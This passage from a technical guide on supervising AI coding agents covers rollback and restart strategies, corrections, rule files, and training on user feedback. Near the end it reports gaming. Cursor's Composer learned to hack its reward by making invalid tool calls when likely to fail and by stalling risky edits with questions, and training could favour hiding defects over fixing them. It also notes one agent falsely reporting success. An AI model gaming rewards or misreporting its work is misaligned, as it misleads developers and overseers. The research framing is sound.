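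Small differences in these results could be chance. When HiSentinel's developers changed only how the monitor stored text between steps, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. The monitor helped a stronger agent less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 33 tasks with the monitor and 30 without it, and using the monitor increased average token use by more than half.

A missed error seems to do more harm than a false alarm when the monitor warns only the agent. Versions of HiSentinel that raised fewer false alarms also missed more errors, and they solved only 17 or 18 tasks. An agent can often ignore a mistaken warning. False alarms do more harm when they go to a developer instead.

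For the billing project, a developer could reasonably review the agent's assumptions before its first edit, then let a program watch for loops and error messages the agent hasn't addressed. An automated monitor should receive the original request as well as the trajectory, because access to the requirements made the largest difference in detecting errors that can't be seen from the agent's behaviour alone.

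## Choosing between forward repair, rollback and restart

After a supervisor stops an agent that has made an error, the agent can repair the error from its current state, go back to a checkpoint or start again. Zhuang and colleagues compared all three on the same tasks. Their tool, AgentRewind, lets the agent decide when to go back and how far, but the results are also useful to developers who make that decision themselves.

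### How AgentRewind goes back

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. In the notation of the agent loop, the checkpoint at step t is

d_t = (c_t, s_t),

where c_t is the context and s_t is the state of the files. Because the tool saves the two as a pair, an agent that goes back has a context that matches the files on disk.

The agent gets two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints and summarises what the agent did after each and which files changed. The other returns to the checkpoint the agent picks. It requires the agent to write a note to carry back, which might record the ideas that proved false and what to try instead. If m is the new note and M is the collection of notes so far, going back to checkpoint k has three effects:

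- M ← M ∪ {m}
- s′_k = s_k
- c′_k = Inject(c_k, M)

The files and the context return to their saved state, except that the context now also includes the new note and any earlier ones. An agent on its third try therefore reads the notes from both earlier tries.

AgentRewind takes the results of commands that came before the checkpoint from a log instead of rerunning them. If the billing agent sent a test email at step 3, going back to step 10 does not send it again.

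### A benchmark with ordered requirements

Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench by rewriting tasks from five existing benchmarks. Each of its 82 assignments has between 5 and 12 requirements in a fixed order. The agent receives a written request but never sees the list of requirements. When it submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and reports only the symptom of the first failure, without naming the script or command at fault. A run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one.

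In one assignment, an agent had to remove passwords that developers had committed to a project's Git history. It also had to recover colleagues' unfinished work, which survived only in commits that no branch pointed to. Removing the passwords involves erasing all such commits. If the agent does this before recovering the work, it destroys the work, and no later edit can bring it back.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a solution without rollback for each assignment, confirming that rollback is never necessary, even though many of the assignments involve operations that can't be undone.

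### How the three strategies compared

The next table gives success rates on MettleBench and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of MettleBench's five sources. In the restart strategy, each attempt began with the original files and a context that was empty except for a growing record of feedback on earlier attempts.

| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
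|---|---|---|---|
| Forward repair | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rollback with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rollback scored highest in every column, but some of its leads are more certain than others. On MettleBench, where the figures are averages of three runs, it clearly beat forward repair with both models. Its lead over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench, the percentages correspond to 74 tasks for rollback, 70 for forward repair and 63 for restarting. Rollback's four-task lead over forward repair could be due to chance.

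Restarting beat forward repair on MettleBench but lost to it on Terminal-Bench, probably because a restart brings back files that forward repair can't recreate, which matters more in MettleBench. On tasks where the agent can fix most mistakes in place, a restart mainly throws away good work. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the opposite results mean that neither strategy is better in general.

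Rollback helped modestly on the shortest MettleBench tasks, measured by the number of steps forward repair took, and much more on the longer ones. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the success rates don't show which strategy would work best under such a limit.

In a separate experiment, Zhuang and colleagues compared forward repair and rollback from identical starting points. They took 50 forward-repair runs that had failed five times in a row at the same requirement and made two copies of each run's files and context. Both copies received a message about the repeated failure and a request for a different approach, but only one could roll back. Forward repair rescued 4 of the 50 runs (8%) and rollback rescued 15 (30%), so most runs still failed even with rollback.

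In all these experiments, the agent learned from an outside check that its work had failed and which requirement to look at. For the AgentRewind agent, the message also included a prompt to consider going back. A developer's project rarely has such a complete check, and agents are poor at recognising their own failures, so an agent with the same tool might not use it in time. The tool also can't undo damage outside the project's folder, so the results don't apply to such damage.

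### When a partial rollback is worse than none

The earlier results for restoring only the files or only the context come from an experiment in which Zhuang and colleagues switched off one part of AgentRewind at a time. They also tested AgentRewind without the note.

| What happened when the agent went back | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files and context restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, context left as it was | 65.9% |
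| No going back (forward repair) | 62.2% |
| Files and context restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored and note added, files left as they were | 43.9% |

Rolling back without the note was worse than not rolling back. The restored context is the same text that led the model to its mistake, and it contains no warning. In forward repair, the agent can at least see the record of its failure. The model in the experiment also always chose its most likely output, which makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. Ordinary coding tools usually allow more randomness, so omitting the note may do less harm there, but a developer who rewinds a conversation should still say in the next prompt what went wrong.

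Leaving the files unrestored hurt results the most, presumably because of the mismatch between files and context described earlier. Restoring the files but keeping the whole conversation solved only three more tasks than forward repair. The conversation still contained the abandoned reasoning and an outdated account of the files.

### The Astropy task under each strategy

The astronomy task described earlier shows what each strategy keeps and loses. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the Astropy library and to catalogue image files, but a wrong setting made its catalogue program overwrite six malformed test files.

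Under forward repair, the agent kept its work on the library but could not recreate the original test files, which made one of the ten requirements impossible to meet.

Restarting restored the original files each time, but the agent then had to repeat the whole assignment. None of the 26 attempts got everything right, and the mistakes varied. In some attempts the agent damaged the test files again, while in others it left out an entry in the list of changes or didn't finish the record of which files the catalogue covered.

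With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it ran the catalogue program and had a note about the damage the earlier setting had caused. It then chose a setting that copied the unreadable files without changing them, and met every requirement.

Rollback worked so well here because the useful work came before the error. If the agent had built the catalogue first and repaired the library afterwards, rolling back would have discarded the repair as well. A developer with a Git commit containing the six files could have restored only those files and rerun the catalogue program with the right setting, which would have taken less work.

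### Going back to the cause

The checkpoint just before a visible failure often already contains the mistake that caused it. In one example, an agent was setting up a computer to run a project called DataHub, and its seventh command installed the wrong version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Nothing failed until the fourteenth command, when the project's web pages would not start. Undoing the last command or two would have left the wrong version in place.

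Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, built a system for this kind of setup work. It groups commands into blocks by purpose, such as installing the language or the project's packages, and handles each block as follows:

1. It runs the block, checks the result and saves a checkpoint if the check passes.
2. If the block fails, the agent tries to repair it. The system accepts a repair only if the corrected block also runs cleanly from the previous checkpoint.
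3. If the repairs fail, or the evidence points to an earlier block, the system returns to the checkpoint before that block, repairs it and reruns everything after it.

The researchers compared this method with alternatives on 54 projects, using GPT-5.4. A project counted as a success if any of three runs worked.

| Method of recovery | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Repair the block, or roll back to the block at fault | 90.7% |
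| Run single commands and repair forward | 77.8% |
| Rewrite the failed block | 74.1% |
| Run single commands and roll back by command | 53.7% |
| Rewrite the whole setup script | 46.3% |

Rolling back by command was 24 points worse than repairing forward, although both methods ran one command at a time. A rollback that doesn't reach the cause loses recent work without removing the fault. Saving at arbitrary points didn't solve the problem either, as the success rate was 48.1% when Li and colleagues divided the commands into eight fixed groups instead of grouping them by purpose. These results support saving after each meaningful, tested unit of work, although they come from installing software, not writing it.

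The system needed to roll back in only 20 cases across four benchmarks, and 14 of those succeeded. On three of the benchmarks, a rollback took an average of 10 to 38 minutes because the system had to rerun the later blocks, while an ordinary repair took less than five minutes. Trying a local repair first therefore makes sense when the fault may be local.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent fixes the running system but doesn't write the fix into the setup script. Only 25.9% of projects then worked on a clean machine. Similarly, when a developer types a command by hand to get a program working, the fix can disappear at the next restart unless someone records the command.

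The best place to resume may be in an earlier attempt. *SPROUT* (2026) is a method for collecting examples of agents' work for training. After a failure, the model writes down why the attempt failed, what progress is reusable and which earlier points could still lead to success. It then picks a point from any attempt so far and replaces the action that followed it. A developer who has committed each attempt to its own branch can do the same, for example by starting a third attempt from halfway through the first.

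### What a fresh attempt should inherit

A restart discards useful edits along with false beliefs, and the two effects can cancel out. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system mentioned earlier that stops unpromising runs to save tokens, and also tests what to do after stopping a run. The agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, fixed reported bugs in real projects. When a monitor predicted failure, the harness started a new run with an empty context.

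| After the monitor stopped a run | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No monitor, every run continued | 66.6% |
| New run with nothing carried over | 66.8% |
| New run with the old edits available | 71.8% |

The monitor's threshold was set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The new runs started with nothing carried over and had to solve those bugs again, which apparently offset the gains from restarting runs that would have failed. This is consistent with Srinivasan and colleagues' simulation, in which letting runs continue usually beat starting afresh.

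In the better version, the new agent received the old edits as a removable layer that was off at first. The prompt described the layer as unverified work from a stopped attempt, and the agent could read, apply, or ignore the edits. This kept useful code available without the reasoning that had produced it. With a stricter monitor, the method improved results by 3 to 4 percentage points on three models but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens.

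Wang and colleagues did not carry over a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries drew the new agent back into the old line of reasoning. The note served a different purpose in AgentRewind, where removing it cut success from 87.8% to 51.2%. AgentRewind's agent returned to a context that already contained its earlier reasoning, and it learned from the note which parts had proved wrong. A fresh agent has no such reasoning to correct, and a long account of the failed attempt may introduce it. Neither experiment compared short notes with long summaries in the same setting. Until one does, it is reasonable to pass on facts that someone has checked, such as "refunds are positive numbers with a label", and to leave out the failed agent's theories.

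### Repeated repairs bring diminishing returns

Forward repair is cheap to try once, but its value tends to fall with each failure. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, modelled this decline for 18 models that wrote short Python programs and then tried to fix the ones that failed. Their formula is

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E(t) is the effectiveness of repair attempt t, E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. The number of attempts before effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent is

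t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the decay rate λ was 1.11. Effectiveness therefore halves after ln(2)/1.11, or 0.62 attempts, and falls by 80% after 1.44 attempts, which round up to one and two attempts. For most of the models, effectiveness fell by 80% after two to four attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn used these points to time fresh starts. They cleared the model's conversation and gave it only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. With a fresh start at the 50% point, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B's from 84.1% to 92.1%. The paper's text describes improvement in every model tested, but in its results two of the nine did slightly worse at the 50% point, by about one problem each. All nine improved with a fresh start at the 80% point, some by only a problem or two.

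The decline could happen even if models don't get worse at debugging as they go. Suppose 100 programs fail, and on any attempt the model has an 80% chance of fixing each of 50 easy ones and a 5% chance of fixing each of 50 hard ones. On average, it fixes 42.5% of the programs on the first attempt. The programs still failing are mostly hard ones, so it fixes only 18% of those left on the second attempt and 8% of those left on the third, although its ability has not changed. The benefit of clearing the conversation is better evidence that earlier attempts can make later ones less likely to succeed.

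These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the exact limits don't apply to a current agent working on a large project. Most of the models were small, starting a short program over discards almost no work, and the curve fit three models poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the problems too quickly for the researchers to fit a curve.

Li and colleagues' newer results suggest that the number of repairs is a useful but not always reliable sign that a project will fail. On one benchmark, failed projects averaged 7.2 repairs and successful ones averaged 2.1. On another, both averaged 1.6. A third failed repair is a good reason to look for an earlier cause, though there may not be one.

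### Correct patches that agents overwrite

An agent's latest version of the code is sometimes worse than an earlier one. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed attempts to fix bugs in which the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. Its method, TRAJEVAL, compares the agent's steps in each attempt with the fix the project's developers accepted. In 97 attempts (10.6%), the agent produced something close to the accepted fix and then damaged or replaced it, typically about six steps later. In five, an earlier edit was identical to the accepted fix.

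One of the five concerned Django, a program for building websites. The correct fix was to skip a length check when a text field had no maximum length, and the agent made that change at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it made the change again but replaced a larger piece of code, deleting a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

Kim and colleagues submitted the five earlier edits, and all of them passed the full tests. A harness that kept each passing version would have saved these fixes, but the researchers tested the edits afterwards and didn't run an agent with such a harness. The five cases are only 0.5% of the 914 failures. Another 25 edits were nearly identical to the accepted fix, but they couldn't be tested reliably.

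Saving every passing version also requires a test that detects the bug. The benchmark had such tests because the bugs had already been fixed, but a developer with a new bug has to write one. Running the tests after every relevant edit could mean 10 to 40 times as many test runs, so a developer with slow tests might run only the one that reproduces the bug and run the rest later.

Among the 914 failures, this kind of damage was about as common in short runs as in long ones, at roughly 10% to 11%. Repeated edits that left nothing useful behind rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. The developer should therefore save a working version as soon as the tests pass, even early in a session, and ask the agent for a reason before it changes that version again.

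### A decision procedure

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for choosing between forward repair, rollback and restart, but the results suggest an order for the supervisor's decisions. These decisions come after the supervisor has committed the current state, saved the trajectory and dealt separately with any damage the checkpoints don't cover.

1. **Find out how local the error is.** If it affects one place and nothing else depends on it, ask for a forward repair. If it began earlier, find the last checkpoint before the cause, which may be well before the first error message.
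2. **Look for good work that came after the error.** If there is little, roll back. If there is a lot, reverse only the faulty change, or roll back and then copy over the useful commits one at a time. Test them again, because they may rely on the mistake.
3. **Check the conversation for false conclusions.** If the agent has built its plan on one, restore the files and the conversation to the same point, and add a short note on what proved false. If the files are sound and only the conversation is confused, open a new session and have the agent read the current files first.
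4. **Count the failed repairs.** After two failures at the same check, stop and look for an earlier cause before allowing a third. If an earlier version passed, compare the current code with it.
5. **Restart if no clean checkpoint exists or almost nothing is worth keeping.** Make the old edits available as unverified work, so the new agent can use them without having to trust them.

The limit of two repairs is a rule of thumb. A simple calculation shows when another repair is worth trying. Let f be the time a repair takes, p the chance that it works, and B the time needed to roll back and redo the lost work. If a failed repair leads to a rollback, trying the repair first takes an average of f + (1 − p)B, compared with B for rolling back at once. The repair is worth trying when

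f < pB.

Suppose a repair takes 5 minutes and a rollback takes 15. Trying the repair first saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. With a 60% chance, it takes an average of 11 minutes, including the rollback if the repair fails. If a second attempt has only a 25% chance, the average is 16.25 minutes, and the developer should roll back instead. A rollback takes longer when much good work has to be redone, so more repairs are then worth trying. The calculation assumes that a failed repair does no further damage, which was not true when the Astropy agent's program overwrote files.

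The next table applies the procedure to the billing project.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The last edit contains a mistyped column name, and the test identifies it | Forward repair |
| The agent assumed that refunds are negative, then changed the code and the sample data to match | Roll back the files and conversation to before the assumption, with a note on how the program stores refunds |
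| The agent made the same assumption but later built a good invoice page that doesn't use refunds | Roll back, then copy over the invoice page and test it |
| The refund test passed an hour ago, and later tidying broke it | Return to the version that passed and keep the fix |
| The agent has worked from an outdated copy of the project since the first step | Restart from the current copy, with the old edits available for reference |

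## Writing a correction that the agent follows and keeps

Whether the developer chooses forward repair, rollback or restart, the next attempt depends on what the agent learns about the last one. AgentRewind's success rate fell sharply when the agent rolled back without a note on its failed attempt. A correction typed into the conversation serves the same purpose as that note, so its content matters.

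### What a correction should contain

A useful correction covers the observed failure, the expected behaviour, the evidence, the scope of the change and what must stay the same. Suppose the developer of the billing program writes, "Refunds are still broken, please fix." This doesn't specify which refund is wrong, and the agent could hide the symptom by editing the sample data. The next table shows a more precise version.

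| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed failure | "The account page shows net payments of 40 for customer 1042." |
| Expected behaviour | "It should show 0, because she paid 100 and we refunded 40 and then 60." |
| Evidence | "The two-refund test fails with 'expected 0, got 40'. The program stores refunds as positive numbers with a label." |
| Scope | "Change only the function that calculates net payments." |
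| What must stay | "Leave the sample data, the existing tests and the page layout alone." |

The last two parts are easy to forget, although violated constraints are the most common complaint in real sessions. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a Thoughtworks developer's account of working with agents, gives examples of what can happen without them. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit without checking why the build needed so much. A correction with the constraint "the build should fit within the current limit" would have ruled this out. In another case, the agent tried to convert every component of a user interface at once. Converting one component first and connecting it to the rest of the system would have tested the approach.

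### Detailed feedback helps if it is right

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on faulty Python code. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each received the code, a description of what it should do and one kind of feedback at a time. The table shows how often they repaired the code in one attempt.

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Expert advice, test results, analyser warnings and the bare message together | 63.6% |
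| Expert advice, from a model that had seen the correct code | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Bare message that the code is wrong and needs fixing | 53.1% |
| Static analyser warnings | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the correct code | 48.8% |

The bare message worked better than advice from GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model that had to guess at the fault. The message worked as well as it did partly because the description already told the models what the code should do. The expert's lead is probably inflated, because the expert had seen the answer and could nearly dictate it.

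*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of an earlier version of this experiment and found the same order. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of the programs when given test results, 57.5% when given the bare message and 50.2% when given simulated human comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were higher but followed the same order.

On logical errors in a small set of Java programs, however, test results did no better than the bare message. Lalonde and colleagues suggest that the Java test reports may have contained less information. The tests checked only whether a condition was true, so a failure would not normally show the expected and actual values. Developers can avoid this problem by writing tests that print both values.

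Neither study used feedback written by people, but in Olausson and colleagues' earlier experiment, explanations from human programmers improved GPT-4's repairs. The results are consistent if a correct diagnosis helps and a mistaken one does harm. A developer who has traced the cause should therefore state it, and one who only suspects it should say so or give the agent just the facts.

A user's comment also tells the model which problem the user cares about. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested revised answers in general. Including the comment raised the share of cases in which the model resolved the user's issue from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

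### When a model resists correct feedback

Even accurate feedback sometimes fails. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but the experimenters masked the final answer in its feedback.

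The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. When the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, still had a wrong answer at the end, it was usually because it had not used clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

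Detailed feedback still helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on the competition problems with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues also tried making the models' output more random and rejecting answers they had already given. Both helped, but neither closed the gap. The models' resistance to feedback was not correlated with their confidence or their familiarity with the subject, so its cause remains unknown.

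These are 2025 models, and none of the tasks involved code. As in the AgentRewind experiment, most of the models also ran with settings that encourage repetition. A developer also has the advantage of being able to state the right answer. Still, if an agent has failed twice to act on a correction, repeating it in the same words is unlikely to work. The developer could ask the agent to turn the correction into a failing test before it changes any code. If the agent has misunderstood the correction, the test will show it.

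### When the correction itself is wrong

Developers often edit the code while an agent is working on it, and they make mistakes too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. Its benchmark, SWE-Touch, tests what happens when such an edit conflicts with the task.

The researchers took 200 bug-fixing tasks from real projects and ran three models on each to find the code that mattered most. A separate agent then wrote a small, plausible but wrong edit to that code, averaging seven lines. Let F be the original files, e the user's edit and r the official fix, and let V be 1 if the tests for the bug pass and 0 if they fail. A fully validated edit meets three conditions:

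- V(F + e) = 0
- V(F + r) = 1
- V(F + e + r) = 0

Under the third condition, adding the official fix on top of the edit isn't enough. Of the 192 edits used, 150 met all three conditions. For the other 42, the official fix could no longer be combined with the edited file. The remaining eight tasks had only a message.

The harness applies the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant code. A simulated user claims to have made the edit and asks the agent to build on it. This happens up to three times. In the second message, the user claims to have checked the code, and in the third, the user insists that the agent stop reverting the edit.

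All nine models solved fewer tasks under these conditions, with an average drop of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. The conflicting edit overturned the result in 15.9% of the model-task pairs where the model had previously solved the task in most of its runs.

Some of these reversals are due to chance, because agents' results vary from run to run. After the edit, 215 combinations went from success to failure and 71 went from failure to success, a net loss of 144 out of 1,800, or 8%.

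The interruption itself was not the main problem. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a small edit that moved the code towards the right fix, the models' average success rate changed by only 0.1 points, compared with a drop of 7.2 points with conflicting edits. The comparison isn't exact, since the helpful edit arrived only once per task.

### Deference and failure to notice

In 63.3% of 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without the user's edit, the conflicting behaviour from that edit was still active in the final code. An agent may leave such an edit in place because it defers to the user or because it never notices the conflict, and the figure includes both cases.

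In one example of deference, GPT-5.5 had to stop the Astropy library from automatically converting certain arrays to another type. The user's edit kept the conversion for one kind of array. The agent found the edit, said it would avoid reverting it, and preserved it.

In a task on Django, GLM 5.1 had to make the program save a renamed record to the right database. The user's edit made the program skip every database except the default one. The agent corrected the save command but apparently missed that the edit would stop the new command from running on other databases, as its log has no message about this.

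Claude Opus 4.8 took the user's messages for an attack hidden in a command's output, ignored them and wrote the correct fix. It still failed, because it left three copies of the user's code in the file. Its own check wrongly reported success.

Another experiment tested the message and the edit separately. The table shows the change in each model's success rate, in percentage points, based on one run of each task.

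| What the user did | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent messages only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edited the code silently | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Did both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when nobody had asked it to keep the edit, so pressure from the user can't explain most of its loss. It may have missed the change or treated the unfamiliar code as intentional.

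Agents do better when they challenge a user's mistaken edit, but they can still fail. In a sample of 90 runs, agents acted against the user's last edit in 64, and 18 of those 64 runs still failed. Claude Opus 4.8 removed or revised the edit in 79.3% of its audited failures, often replacing it with another mistake.

SWE-Touch treats the original tests as correct, and its simulated user never admits an error. In real work, an edit that contradicts the task may mean the developer has changed the requirement, so an agent could be as wrong to remove the edit without telling the developer as to keep it. The agent should compare the files with the version it last saw, run the test that defines the task, and report any conflict before continuing.

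Suppose the billing developer changes the code so that only the latest refund counts. The agent could reply that a customer with refunds of 40 and 60 now shows net payments of 40, although the result should be 0 according to the request, and ask whether both refunds should count. If the developer confirms the edit, the requirement has changed and the test must change too. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can put its own version in a separate commit, so that either choice is easy to reverse.

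### Keeping a correction in a rule file

A correction can lose its effect within one conversation. The Thoughtworks developer found that agents followed instructions less reliably as sessions grew longer. A new session normally starts without the correction, which may be one reason the same symptoms recur across sessions.

Developers can record lasting corrections in a rule file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness loads when a session starts. For *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experienced programmers about these files. One had written in several places that the agent must not query the database directly, but the agent still tried to. The programmers also kept adding rules without revising old ones, and one said agents began applying rules where they didn't belong.

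Zoro, the researchers' tool, makes the agent demonstrate that it has followed the rules. It works in three stages:

1. When the agent has written a plan, a language model attaches the relevant rules to each step.
2. Before moving to the next step, the agent must submit evidence for each strict rule, such as the code concerned or a passing test. If any is missing, Zoro refuses to mark the step as complete and lists the unproven rules.
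3. The developer comments on how the agent applied the rules. Afterwards, a model proposes more precise wording for the developer to accept, edit or reject.

Ma and colleagues tested the first two stages on nine tasks in two projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cline. Two software engineers then judged the code and the conversations.

| Condition | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
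| Rule file only | 51% | 64% |
| Rule file, agent marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules attached to the plan, no proof required | 68% | 61% |
| Rules attached to the plan, proof required | 80% | 77% |

The increase from 51% to 80% was statistically significant, but the difference in completed features was not. Proof helped most with rules about the agent's conduct, such as asking before a destructive action. Agents followed these rules 35% of the time with the file alone and 87% with the full system. The rate for rules about the code itself rose less, from 59% to 75%, perhaps because an agent can infer many of these rules from the existing code.

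The full system used about four times as many tokens. The researchers built both projects, wrote the rules for them, and ran each task only once in each condition. They also didn't run a test without a rule file, so the 51% doesn't show how much an ordinary file helps. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which such files didn't reliably improve task success and could make agents spend more effort exploring the project.

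Many of the remaining violations came from vague rules that the agent followed too literally. In a separate study, 12 developers each completed two tasks with Zoro. Of the rules they used in both tasks, 13 failed in the first, and 12 of those worked in the second after the developers refined them. The study had no comparison group, and the second task may have been easier, but the result is still a good reason to revise a failed rule before adding another.

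In the billing project, "be careful with refunds" would be a poor rule. A better one would be "Refunds are positive numbers with a label. Run the two-refund test after any change to billing code." The developer could also have the harness run that test automatically, so the check would not depend on the agent following the rule.

Guidance can also change during a run. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) tested a system that adapted its guidance as Codex worked. On four long tasks, the share of confirmed passes was 37.1% with this system, compared with 29.9% with fixed skill files. The main agent also used 32.2% fewer tokens, but that figure excludes tokens used by the rest of the system.

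Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, provide indirect evidence that past corrections can help a new attempt. They replayed 89 real sessions with a simulated user and two versions of an agent. One had instructions to avoid actions the original user had objected to, and the other had instructions to repeat them. Each replay's score was

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the first request. An agent therefore scored higher if it needed less steering. The agent that avoided the rejected actions won on 52 tasks and lost on 23.

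An agent with no instructions would probably repeat only some of the old mistakes, so the benefit of recording corrections is likely smaller. The researchers designed the experiment to test their simulated user, and the difference was not significant with three other simulators.

### Training later models on users' reactions

A correction can also influence later models if the developer trains them on users' reactions. Cursor first did this for its code-completion feature. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes using data on which suggestions people accepted and rejected.

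Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, mainly in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct, concise code and good communication, and penalties for faults such as unfinished to-do lists. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on a benchmark drawn from Cursor engineers' sessions, compared with 36.0% for the model it started from. Training on more code also contributed to this improvement, so the gain does not measure the value of user corrections.

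*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before the next release. In a comparison on live traffic, agent edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

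These gains are modest, and both measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on. The article reports no margin of error and no independent measure of code quality.

If users can't see every defect, a reward based on acceptance can favour work that only looks right. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 70 are correct, 20 have visible defects and 10 have hidden ones. Users reject only the 20 with visible defects, so the agent is rewarded for the 10 with hidden defects as well as the 70 correct ones.

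| Model | Correct | Visible defect | Hidden defect | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| After learning to fix ten visible defects | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| After learning to hide ten visible defects | 70 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

Both trained models earn the same reward, but only one writes more correct code. In the billing program, hiding a defect could mean catching an error in the refund calculation and displaying the last known balance. Training will favour hiding defects if that is easier to learn than fixing them.

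Cursor's developers report that Composer learned to exploit the reward in other ways. At first they discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers then began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks where tests supplied the reward, so replacing users with tests doesn't remove the problem.

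Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get work done. That is plausible for visible failures, such as a page that won't load, but less convincing for hidden defects. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left many of those unresolved while feeling confident in the code.

User feedback may also arrive too early to reflect maintenance problems. Composer usually receives a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the Thoughtworks developer warns that these problems may take weeks or months to appear. The developer describes redundant tests and duplicated components in code that worked. Training on user acceptance could encourage such defects, but the developer doesn't attribute them to it.

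## Judging the software after it is merged

Some defects appear weeks after a developer accepts an agent's work, so finding them requires tracking the code after it becomes part of the project. On GitHub and similar sites, a developer or agent usually proposes a change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. Researchers use four main measures to track merged changes.

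| Measure | What it counts | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | The share of merged changes that someone later undoes | It misses faults that nobody finds and faults that someone fixes with a new edit |
| Survival | How long a line stays in the project before someone changes or deletes it | Developers also change good code to add features, and bad code survives if nobody reads it |
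| Later rewriting, or churn | The number of later edits, relative to the size of the change | Large changes look stable because the edits are divided by more lines |
| Maintenance cost | How much harder the next change becomes | Tasks differ in difficulty, so a fair test needs the same task on two versions of the code |

Survival here is measured from the merge, so it differs from the share of agent code that Baumann and colleagues found in developers' commits.

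### Revert rates for five agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from public GitHub projects, 33,596 written by five agents and 4,027 by people. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages announcing a revert.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
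|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Codex's rate was about half the human rate, and Devin's was significantly higher than the human rate. The differences between people and the other three agents could be due to chance.

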